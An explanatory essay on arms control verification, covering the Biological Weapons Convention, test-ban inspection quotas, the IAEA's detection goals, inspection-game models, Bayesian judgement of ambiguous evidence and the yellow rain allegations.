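The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate and did not require its parties to declare their laboratories. A state that suspected another of a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the mid-1970s, as the convention came into force, the Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons work through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

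In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and outsiders could not settle the question without access to the city. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, provided the breakthrough in 1989 when he defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

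The Soviet case is weaker evidence for inspections than it first appears, because routine visits to declared laboratories might have missed Biopreparat's weapons work, just as inspectors missed Iraq's hidden nuclear programme throughout the 1980s. A right to visit Sverdlovsk at short notice in 1979 would have been more useful, because the pattern of deaths pointed to one place and the Soviet government had offered an explanation that investigators could test.

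Even after learning about the Soviet programme, the United States did not want strong inspections. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, conclude that it passed up an inspection regime in the 1990s mainly to protect its own biodefence work. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) treats the convention as an agreement that may be impossible to verify but can still be valuable because it sets an international norm. Such a norm may restrain governments that care about it, but it does not help detect breaches by other governments.

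### Three inspections or seven

Test-ban negotiators had met the same reluctance long before. Time's *Russia* reported that by 1961 the United States had reduced its demand for on-site inspections in the Soviet Union from 20 a year to 17 and then to 12, and that the Western draft treaty of that period called for 180 control posts worldwide, 19 of them on Soviet territory. In November 1961, Moscow withdrew its offer to allow any inspections. By February 1963, according to Time, the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was again prepared to consider two or three.

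Other differences remained, including how inspectors would work. Each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that neither came from a seismologist. The Kennedy administration was itself divided over how many inspections were necessary, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

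With the same invented figures as before, von Stengel's formula shows that a quota of three gives an 86 per cent chance that inspections run out in time for a violator to test safely. With the American figure of seven, the chance is still 67 per cent.

States could also hide a test from seismographs, for example through cavity decoupling, which means setting off the bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Daley points out that the technique was real but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and conclude that any remaining risk was unacceptable, while supporters could emphasise how difficult the operation would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

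The Soviet fear of spying had a military basis. According to a 1963 analysis for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union mainly worried that inspectors travelling through the country might bring back information about targets, which would help the United States destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

In July 1963, Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Inspectors were no longer needed, and the negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

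### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it exposes military weakness. In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. Without a deal, the second state may respond to arming with an arms race or a war, which is costly for both. A deal avoids those costs, and the monitoring state can offer the other part of the savings as a reward for not arming.

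Let S be the largest reward available. Let a be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and p the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let W be the value of the new weapon to the violator, compared with being caught and punished, and c the cost of the attempt, adjusted slightly because the violator pays it in advance. If monitoring itself does no military harm, a deal can hold when

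[a + p(1 − a)] × S ≥ a × W − c.

The left-hand side is the violator's expected loss from cheating. The violator forfeits the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it. The right-hand side is the violator's expected gain.

Suppose S is 10, W is 40 and c is 1. If the attempt has a 0.1 chance of success in each period, p must be at least 0.22, and if that chance doubles to 0.2, the minimum rises to 0.63. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises steeply when a state can arm quickly, so a country with an advanced nuclear industry needs closer monitoring than one starting from nothing.

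If satellites and spies can meet the requirement, the treaty needs no inspectors. Otherwise the inspected state has to open its territory, and what inspectors see may help an enemy to aim missiles, judge the condition of an army or organise a coup. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by using this information in a war or arms race than by keeping to the treaty. The inspected state's security therefore sets an upper limit on p. If deterrence requires a p of at least 0.6 but the inspected state can safely allow only 0.4, the two states cannot agree on a treaty, although both would prefer one to an arms race.

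When inspection has no military side effects, a deal is always possible in the model, even if the violator could arm quickly and the other state would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, that state would learn of the arming at once and would be no worse off than if there had never been a treaty, and both sides would have saved money until then.

This optimistic result assumes that the injured state is willing to respond to a detected breach, which Iklé worried it might not be. In the model, a detected violator always faces the same arms race or war that it would have faced without a deal, so the chance of response, r, is in effect 1. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman think a modest number would make little difference, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

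### Evidence from three arms races

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each could be observed. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon learn of one. The naval treaties of Washington and London therefore had no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could expand an army quickly.

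Inspectors could have monitored armies and air forces, and Allied inspectors were already doing so in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Britain refused to accept such inspections itself. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The government also feared that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed how little Britain had to fight with.

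Coe and Vaynman cite French and British officials who thought that the inspections in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had worked. Koch and colleagues count the treaty among their four cases of failed compliance. They find that fear of detection and response restrained Germany somewhat in the 1920s, but far from completely. Evidently, the monitoring satisfied these officials but did not prevent violations.

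The best evidence for the trade-off comes from the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the two sides changed the proposed inspections and then reached agreement. The missiles were carried on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

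In the second round, the Americans proposed continuous access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the forbidden type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspection, concluding that their generals were resisting it more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

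The sensor solved a real problem, but other things also changed, above all the Soviet leadership, and Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival may have mattered as much. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the uncertainty created by changes of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

Iraq is the most dramatic and most disputed case. By 1996 it had suspended its forbidden programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life and his regime. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. The disputed sites included his palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. That service was also responsible for hiding weapons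 programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting a new request from inspectors would endanger the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide. US intelligence judged in 2002 that the weapons programmes continued, but based this almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had concealed so much in the past, the lack of direct evidence did not reassure analysts. Iraq had made the problem worse in 1991 by secretly destroying many of its weapons, which left it unable to document what had become of them.

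Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened, but this is doubtful. In late 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq readmitted inspectors with the right to enter any site, including palaces. The inspectors found no active weapons programmes, asked for a few more months, and had to leave when the invasion began. Washington may have wanted regime change whatever they reported. Saddam also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, which gave Iraq a reason for secrecy apart from his safety.

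Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The figure shows that the cases matter, but it does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley summarises, separate two properties that the term "dual use" usually combines. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much else an inspector will see.

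Missiles in fixed silos are easy to distinguish and stand apart from ordinary industry. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, however, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme as for its missiles. The Americans wanted inspections to tell the two apart, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were in silos and space rockets stood on well-known launch pads. Satellites had also improved, the change that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, and the SALT I agreements needed no inspectors.

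Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear plants are usually separate from sites for conventional weapons, so inspectors who visit them learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They also recognised that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, and the country eventually accepted them.

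Biotechnology is difficult on both counts. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. He does not think this difficulty alone explains the convention's lack of inspectors, since governments also disagreed over export controls and biodefence, but the difficulty made those disagreements harder to settle. He places the computing clusters used to train AI models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in difficulty.

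Anti-satellite weapons became harder to limit during the 1970s for two reasons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and armed forces and businesses were coming to rely on satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried several times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons but never agreed on a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle included, the United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon, and neither side found a way to verify such claims without exposing other secrets.

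Negotiators can sometimes design around these problems, as they did with the sensor at the missile factory. Another option is to give access to a third party that reports only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, provided both sides trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret. UNSCOM was supposed to be such a body, but Iraq had good reason to believe that American intelligence was using it.

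## How early detection must come to be of use

Even an inspectorate that both sides trust may report a breach too late. After it reports, governments have to decide whether the evidence shows a violation, agree on a response and wait for the response to take effect, and the violator can keep working in the meantime. Detection is timely only if

time to detect + time to judge + time for the response to take effect < time the violator needs.

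Detection, decision and response must together take less time than the violator needs to get what it wants, counting from the first forbidden step. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a weapon. Inspectors detect the breach after 3 months, and the response, a ban on selling the state certain parts, takes 5 months to halt the programme. If governments need 2 months to judge the evidence, the programme stops after 10 months, before the weapon is ready. If they need 6 months, the programme would stop only after 14 months, so the slower decision alone makes the response too late. In this example governments have less than 4 months to decide, and every week that inspectors save on detection gives them another week.

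Governments may need a long time to respond to a suspected breach. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) dates the resolution to September 2026, some 15 months after the agency lost access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

A response that comes too late to stop a weapon can still punish the state that built it, and the prospect of long sanctions may deter even a government that expects to finish the weapon. But a finished weapon gives other states a reason not to respond. A violator that expects to finish before it can be stopped can therefore assume a lower chance of a response, r, as well as counting on keeping its gain.

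### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The safeguards rules of 1971 called for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but gave no figure for either. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers in 1977. The IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

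A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which the agency puts at 441 kg, contains about ten significant quantities.

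The second figure is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency assumes the state already has the necessary plants, has tested its methods and has built all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time to move the material to the plant and assemble the weapon.

The agency then sets a detection goal for each type of material. Cochran quotes these goals from the glossary's previous edition.

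| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

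The deadline for detecting the diversion of irradiated fuel is longer because the fuel is intensely radioactive and the state would first have to chemically separate the plutonium or uranium from it. Deadlines may also be longer in a country where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

The one-month standard is still in use. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify material like Iran's every month but have been unable to since June 2025.

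Deadlines of this kind cover only abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity all at once. Inspectors use material accounting to look for slower removals.

### Too much material and too much time

Cochran criticizes both sets of numbers. He cites an earlier proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the significant quantities by a factor of about eight, to about 1 kg for plutonium and about 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

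The council's own estimates vary with the bomb's yield and the builder's skill. A technically advanced state could produce a one-kiloton explosion with 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. For 20 kilotons, about the force of the Nagasaki bomb, a state with little technical skill would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium. The factor of eight therefore fits a small weapon built by experts. For a beginner's first bomb, 8 kg of plutonium is close to the amount needed once waste is included. A lower figure would also be harder to police, because measurement error in a large plant can already exceed the present figure.

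The criticism of the deadlines is stronger. Cochran accepts the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal, because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he is puzzled by the one-month goal for detection. A state that diverted metal just after an inspection could have its bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors were due to detect the diversion. He argues that even the conversion time is too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff could not write a report and get it through the board to the Security Council in ten days. He adds that the agency inspects less often than its own goals imply, because it lacks resources and member states resist.

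Reprocessing technology has weakened the longer deadlines too. The three-month goal for irradiated fuel assumes that the state has to extract the plutonium. A country with a large reprocessing plant could instead take plutonium that the plant has already extracted. Cochran calculates that it could hide 8 kg within the plant's measurement error in about a month. Conversion would then take one to three weeks.

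The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium has a similar weakness. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller on how centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas, differ from gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method. A diffusion plant needed months to reach full production after switching from reactor fuel to bomb material, whereas a centrifuge plant needs hours. Producing a significant quantity still takes longer, but the state loses little time in the switch. Miller also estimated that a secret centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year could fit into about 500 square metres and run on less than 100 kilowatts.

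These objections are strongest in the case of a state that has secretly prepared everything except the nuclear material. A state that still has to design its bomb needs far longer than ten days, and inspectors or spies may notice the preparations. The 2022 glossary takes this wider view by defining detection time as the time available to detect one step on an "acquisition path", such as diverting spent fuel, reprocessing it in secret or turning the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. According to an Oak Ridge study that Cochran cites, a crude reprocessing plant would take four to six months to build but could deliver its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting up. Spotting the construction by satellite might therefore give governments months to respond, but waiting for the fuel to go missing would leave almost no time.

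### Inspections during the year

Avenhaus models how much earlier detection is worth to an inspector. In the model, a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any breach, so interim inspections serve only to find it sooner. The violator gains steadily until it is detected, then incurs a fixed penalty but keeps what it has gained.

Suppose a breach brings a gain of 1 for every month it goes undetected, or 12 for a full year. Without interim inspections, a state that starts on the first day gains 12 before the inspectors find out at the end of the year, so only a penalty above 12 deters it. One perfect interim inspection halfway through the year lowers that threshold to 6, because a state has only six months before detection whether it starts on the first day or waits until the inspectors have left. Any other fixed date would require a larger penalty, because moving the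 visit lengthens one of the two six-month gaps.

If the interim inspection misses half of all breaches, the best date for it moves earlier, to the end of the fourth month. A state that starts on the first day is then equally likely to be caught after 4 months or to last all 12, an average of 8 months. A state that starts right after the visit also has 8 months, so the penalty must exceed 8 months' gain. In general, if β is the chance that the inspection misses a breach, the penalty must exceed the full year's gain divided by (2 − β).

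False alarms raise the requirement further because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse a complying state one time in five, and the state loses 6 in clearing its name. It then loses 1.2 on average by complying, whereas a state that is already cheating cannot be falsely accused. The penalty has to rise to 8.8 to restore the balance.

If the penalty is somewhat above the minimum, the inspector has some choice of date. In this example, with a penalty of 10, any visit between the end of the second month and about the middle of the sixth will deter the state. An earlier visit leaves too long a gap afterwards, and a later one gives too much time to a state that starts its breach at once.

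### Keeping the date secret

On average, a random inspection date can catch a violation sooner than the best fixed date. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, studied a single perfect interim inspection when the state must choose when to start its violation without knowing when the inspectors will come. The inspector's best plan is to draw a date from roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates in that period somewhat more likely. If the state starts at any time in that period, it can expect to go undetected for about 4.4 months (1/e of a year, where e ≈ 2.718), compared with 6 months for a fixed date. After that period no interim inspection is needed, because the year-end inspection is less than 4.4 months away.

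Part of the benefit remains even if inspectors can come only on certain days. The state can expect to go undetected for 5.5 months if there are three possible dates, three months apart, and for 4.7 months if there are 12 evenly spaced dates.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extended this kind of model to a single inspection whose result can be wrong. Avenhaus gives formulas for both kinds of error. With the same figures as before, these formulas yield the following minimum penalties.

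| Quality of the interim inspection | Fixed date | Random date |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 6 | 4.4 |
| Misses half of all breaches | 8 | 7.3 |
| Also raises a false alarm one time in five | 8.8 | 8.2 |

Surprise inspections help most when inspectors have good instruments. If an inspection misses half of the violations it should find, choosing its date at random reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating by less than a tenth.

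The advantage disappears if the state can see when the inspectors have made their only visit and start its breach afterwards, as in von Stengel's game.

Timing matters even more when a violator's gain does not grow steadily. An unfinished bomb is of little use, so a violator may gain nothing for months and then a great deal at once. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, handles this case by setting a critical time, the longest that inspectors can take to detect a breach and still meet the treaty's purpose. The paper covers both a state that can use what it learns during the year and one that cannot.

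A state that can watch for inspectors before it starts a violation is harder to deter than one that must fix its starting date in advance, as a small example (not from the paper) shows. Suppose the critical time is three months and the inspectors make one perfect interim visit, after three, six or nine months with equal probability. A state that fixes its starting date in advance faces at least a one-in-three chance of timely detection, which is enough to deter a violator whose threshold is 0.2 if a response is certain. A state that can watch for the inspectors waits for their visit. Two times in three they come after three or six months, and the state then has at least six months to violate before the next inspection. If they come after nine months, it complies and loses nothing. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to visit on all three dates.

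An inspectorate can make more visits without doing more work, because each visit can be less thorough. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, show that it can reach the same expected detection time with a few visits that seldom miss a breach or with many that miss breaches more often. For nuclear plants, the visits they have in mind involve quick tasks such as checking seals.

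In all these models, the penalty falls at the moment of detection. If the breach continues while governments debate, their delay adds to the violator's gain. In the example with one perfect visit on a fixed date, two months of debate raise the penalty needed from 6 to 8. Instruments that missed half of all breaches would raise it by the same amount. Where a board is slow, speeding up its decisions may therefore improve deterrence as much as buying better equipment.

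### What early detection makes possible

Early detection also gives governments more ways to respond. Suppose the state needs 12 months to build its weapon and governments need 2 months to judge the evidence. If inspectors detect the breach after 1 month, governments have 9 months left to respond. They can ask for an explanation in private and still have time for a ban on parts that takes 5 months to work. If inspectors detect the breach after 8 months, governments have only 2 months left, which is too late for the ban to work. They then have to choose between something fast and dangerous, such as an air strike, and letting the state finish the weapon.

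A violator can expect governments to be more willing to stop selling parts than to start a war. Early detection may therefore raise r as well as leaving time for the response to work. A violator detected early has also invested less in the programme and can abandon it more easily.

Early signs of a breach, however, are usually ambiguous. An order for high-strength steel might be for centrifuges or for an ordinary factory, and governments may argue about which it is until the time that inspectors gained has run out. A state that learns it is under suspicion may also speed up its work, leaving less time to respond.

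Some breaches can be completed before other states can respond, however early inspectors detect them. A state that already holds plutonium metal and has everything else ready needs only days to build a weapon, while boards and parliaments need weeks or months to respond. In such cases a treaty can do more by lengthening the time a violator needs, for instance by limiting stocks of material or numbers of centrifuges. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this, and aimed to keep breakout at least a year away. The parties can also agree on their response in advance, so that they have less to decide after detection. An AI treaty could face the same problem, since a forbidden training run might last only weeks or months.

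Other breaches bring a gain that nobody can take back. Seismographs can detect a large underground nuclear test within minutes, but by then the state that carried it out already has its measurements. Another party can respond by testing too, which may cancel the advantage, or by imposing a penalty that outweighs the value of the knowledge.

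## Deciding that evidence amounts to a violation

Early evidence of a breach is useful only if someone decides to act on it. Evidence from instruments and informants is seldom conclusive, so a government or agency has to choose how strong it must be before making an accusation. If it accuses on slight evidence, it will miss few breaches but accuse many complying states. Waiting until it is nearly certain will make false accusations rare but let many violators escape.

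The game theorist O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, thinks that the word "detecting" hides the decision about whether evidence amounts to a violation. In 1979 American intelligence agencies rated verification only by the chance of detecting a violation, and called anything above 90 per cent "high confidence". A government could score 100 per cent on this scale by declaring a violation whatever its instruments showed. A meaningful rating must also include the rate of false alarms.

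### Setting the threshold

As in the models of inspection timing, false alarms weaken deterrence by making compliance less attractive. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989), a study from the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, expresses this in a formula. In it, x is the chance that the inspecting side responds if the state cheats, and y is the chance that it leaves the state alone if the state complies, so the false alarm rate is 1 − y. Like p × r in the basic deterrence condition, x covers both detection and response.

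The formula rates outcomes from the inspected state's point of view. The best, a breach that nobody answers, scores 1, and the worst, a false accusation, scores 0. V2 is the value of a breach that the other side answers, and V3 the value of compliance that the other side accepts. Complying is then worth yV3 on average and cheating is worth xV2 + (1 − x), so the state complies when

x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1.

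If V2 is 0.2 and V3 is 0.8, the condition simplifies to x + y > 1.25, and three inspectors with different thresholds get different results.

| Inspector | x | y | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.44 | Complies |
| Trigger-happy | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | Cheats |
| Hesitant | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.76 | Cheats |

The trigger-happy inspector responds to almost every breach but accuses a complying state four times out of five. The hesitant inspector seldom accuses anyone wrongly but doesn't respond to most breaches. With the balanced inspector's false alarm rate of 0.4, x has to exceed 0.65, compared with 0.25 if there were no false alarms.

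Moving the threshold raises either x or y and lowers the other. To raise both, the inspector needs a better system. Lippitz and Strait considered adding short-notice inspections of suspect sites, which the United States wanted in a treaty on strategic weapons. Such inspections raise y because they can clear an innocent state. Their effect on x is less certain. They can confirm a suspicion that was too weak to act on, but a violator may refuse entry or move the weapons first. If inspectors then find nothing, a government can hardly act on satellite evidence that it might otherwise have accepted.

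Inspections can strengthen deterrence even when they lower x. If they reduce x from 0.7 to 0.5 but raise y from 0.5 to 0.9, their sum rises from 1.2 to 1.4, and a state that would have cheated complies instead.

### Why better verification can leave more doubt

After an alarm, a government has to judge how likely it is that the other state has cheated. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, the odds of cheating after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the state has cheated than if it has not.

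Better instruments can make an alarm more likely to be false, because they also deter cheating. Suppose a government puts the chance of cheating at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and then receives evidence that is 20 times more likely if the other state is cheating than if it is complying. The odds become 5 to 1, a probability of about 0.83. Now suppose the government installs better instruments, whose alarms are 40 times more likely if the other state is cheating. The other state knows about them and is much less tempted to cheat, so the prior probability falls to 0.01. After an alarm, the odds are 40 to 99, a probability of only about 0.29, so the alarm is probably false even though the evidence is twice as strong.

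O'Neill obtains a similar result from a model in which the inspecting government does not know how tempted the other state is to cheat. The original test signals guilt in 30 per cent of breaches and 20 per cent of cases of compliance. An improved test signals guilt in 76 per cent of breaches and 10 per cent of cases of compliance. With the improved test, the frequency of cheating drops from 53 to 12 per cent. But the probability that the state has cheated, given a signal of guilt, also drops, from 0.63 to 0.50, which is complete uncertainty. The inspecting government is still better off, because it faces fewer breaches and can put much more trust in a signal of innocence.

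O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted treaties to produce as little ambiguity as possible. He argued that verification should reduce breaches and false alarms, whether or not it made governments' decisions easier. His result shows only what can happen. In another of his examples, a better test slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. This happens because the test works best for a cautious government and so encourages caution. But false accusations fall by more than half, and the government prefers the new test.

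A government can know whether to accuse another state of a violation even when it is unsure that one occurred. Let F be the harm from accusing an innocent state and M the harm from letting a guilty one escape. The government should accuse when the probability of guilt exceeds F / (F + M). If M is four times F, the threshold is 0.2, so a government that puts the probability at 0.29 should accuse. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the same government should stay silent.

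In O'Neill's main example, the improved test makes accusing and staying silent equally attractive to the government after a signal of guilt. The government accuses about 62 per cent of the time, which is often enough to restrain the other state. This arrangement is fragile because a government that trusts its deterrent has good reason to dismiss an alarm, and the deterrent fails if the other state expects it to do so.

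Bayes' rule also explains why reasonable people disagree about the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is 20 times more likely if there was a violation than if there wasn't. An analyst who initially put the probability of a violation at 0.2 would raise it to 0.83, while a colleague who started at 0.01 would raise it to only 0.17. O'Neill compared 12 charges that the Reagan administration made against the Soviet Union with the replies of the Arms Control Association, which favoured arms control. Six of the disputes were mainly about facts, two about the wording of treaties, and two about both. The best-known factual dispute concerned "yellow rain".

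### The yellow rain allegations

On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use against resistance fighters in Laos and Cambodia, and of using them itself in Afghanistan. If he was right, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) sets out the evidence. Refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people bleed and die. A laboratory in Minnesota found fungal toxins on leaves from Cambodia, and defectors said Soviet advisers had handled chemical weapons.

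American intelligence agencies conceded that they lacked scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing". No kind of evidence was strong enough alone, so the case rested on the combination. Combining evidence works only if the pieces are independent. Suppose there are four pieces, each twice as likely to appear if the attacks happened as if they didn't. If the pieces are independent, all four together are 16 times as likely if the attacks happened, which raises a prior probability of 0.2 to 0.8. If all four repeat the same rumour, they count as one piece and raise it only to 0.33. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former officers of a Hmong army that the CIA had supported. Hmong military leaders also chose many of the people whom American officials interviewed.

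The physical evidence weakened as well. In 1982 British government scientists found that the yellow samples consisted mainly of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and his colleagues argued that the spots were bee droppings, and in 1984 they watched swarms of wild honeybees in Thailand produce yellow showers. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 samples from alleged attacks and found none of the toxins.

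Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins can disappear from leaves within a week, and that bees did not explain the illnesses or the match between reported attacks and military operations. By 2001 the United States had not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia, but Robert Gates had called the charge about Afghanistan false during his 1991 confirmation hearing as CIA director.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme made the suspicion reasonable but did not prove this particular charge. Ken Alibek, a defector who had been deputy head of Biopreparat, doubted that the country could have produced these toxins in large amounts without his knowledge, though he admitted that he did not know about every military programme.

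A United Nations team could not determine whether the alleged chemical attacks had happened because Laos and Vietnam refused it access to the sites. It reported in 1982 that the allegations were unproven but that it could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. Refusing access had helped the accused governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention later gave investigators the right to visit such sites, take samples and interview witnesses.

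American officials also said they had compelling evidence that was too secret to release. The Stockholm institute replied in its 1986 yearbook, which Tucker quotes, that it would be wrong to pay attention to such statements. Governments often face this dilemma. Publishing an intercepted message may show a violator how to avoid the next interception, but withholding it gives other countries a reason, or an excuse, not to act.

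Roberts concludes that the failure of the yellow rain charges led many American allies to doubt that Washington could handle its evidence reliably. Such doubt can weaken deterrence for years, because a violator that expects the accuser's allies to reject a true charge will have a lower estimate of r, the chance of a response.

In August 1998, the United States bombed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, saying that the factory had made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The public evidence was a single soil sample that no neutral laboratory had confirmed, and the strike was widely criticised. Yellow rain is only part of the reason for the later scepticism. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to help punish a violator.

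Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the decision to speak out on yellow rain. He argued that intelligence can rarely meet a courtroom standard and that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. Tucker suggests using different standards for different actions. Evidence that a violation is more likely than not may justify voicing concern or demanding an inspection, but punitive sanctions should require something close to the criminal standard of proof. This fits the formula for accusing, since an unnecessary inspection harms an innocent state less than undeserved sanctions do, so F is smaller and the threshold lower for an inspection. Tucker's approach would also have met much of Feith's concern, because the United States could have pressed for an investigation without claiming to know the answer already.

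### Adequate verification or certainty

Governments argue about uncertainty both before they sign a treaty and after a suspected violation. While negotiating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the American official Paul Nitze defined verification as effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* explains that this test does not require complete certainty. Under the test, some small breaches can go undetected, provided they do not add up to a military advantage.

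Other officials demanded more, including President Reagan, who told Congress in 1985 that strict compliance with every provision was fundamental. O'Neill warned that opponents of arms control could block worthwhile treaties by combining this principle with a demand for unambiguous evidence, because no available technology could satisfy both.

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that deciding how to judge compliance is a political problem in its own right. In her account of the test-ban talks, players who did not want significant arms control repeatedly made it harder to agree on verification so that they could prevent or minimise a deal. Her history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

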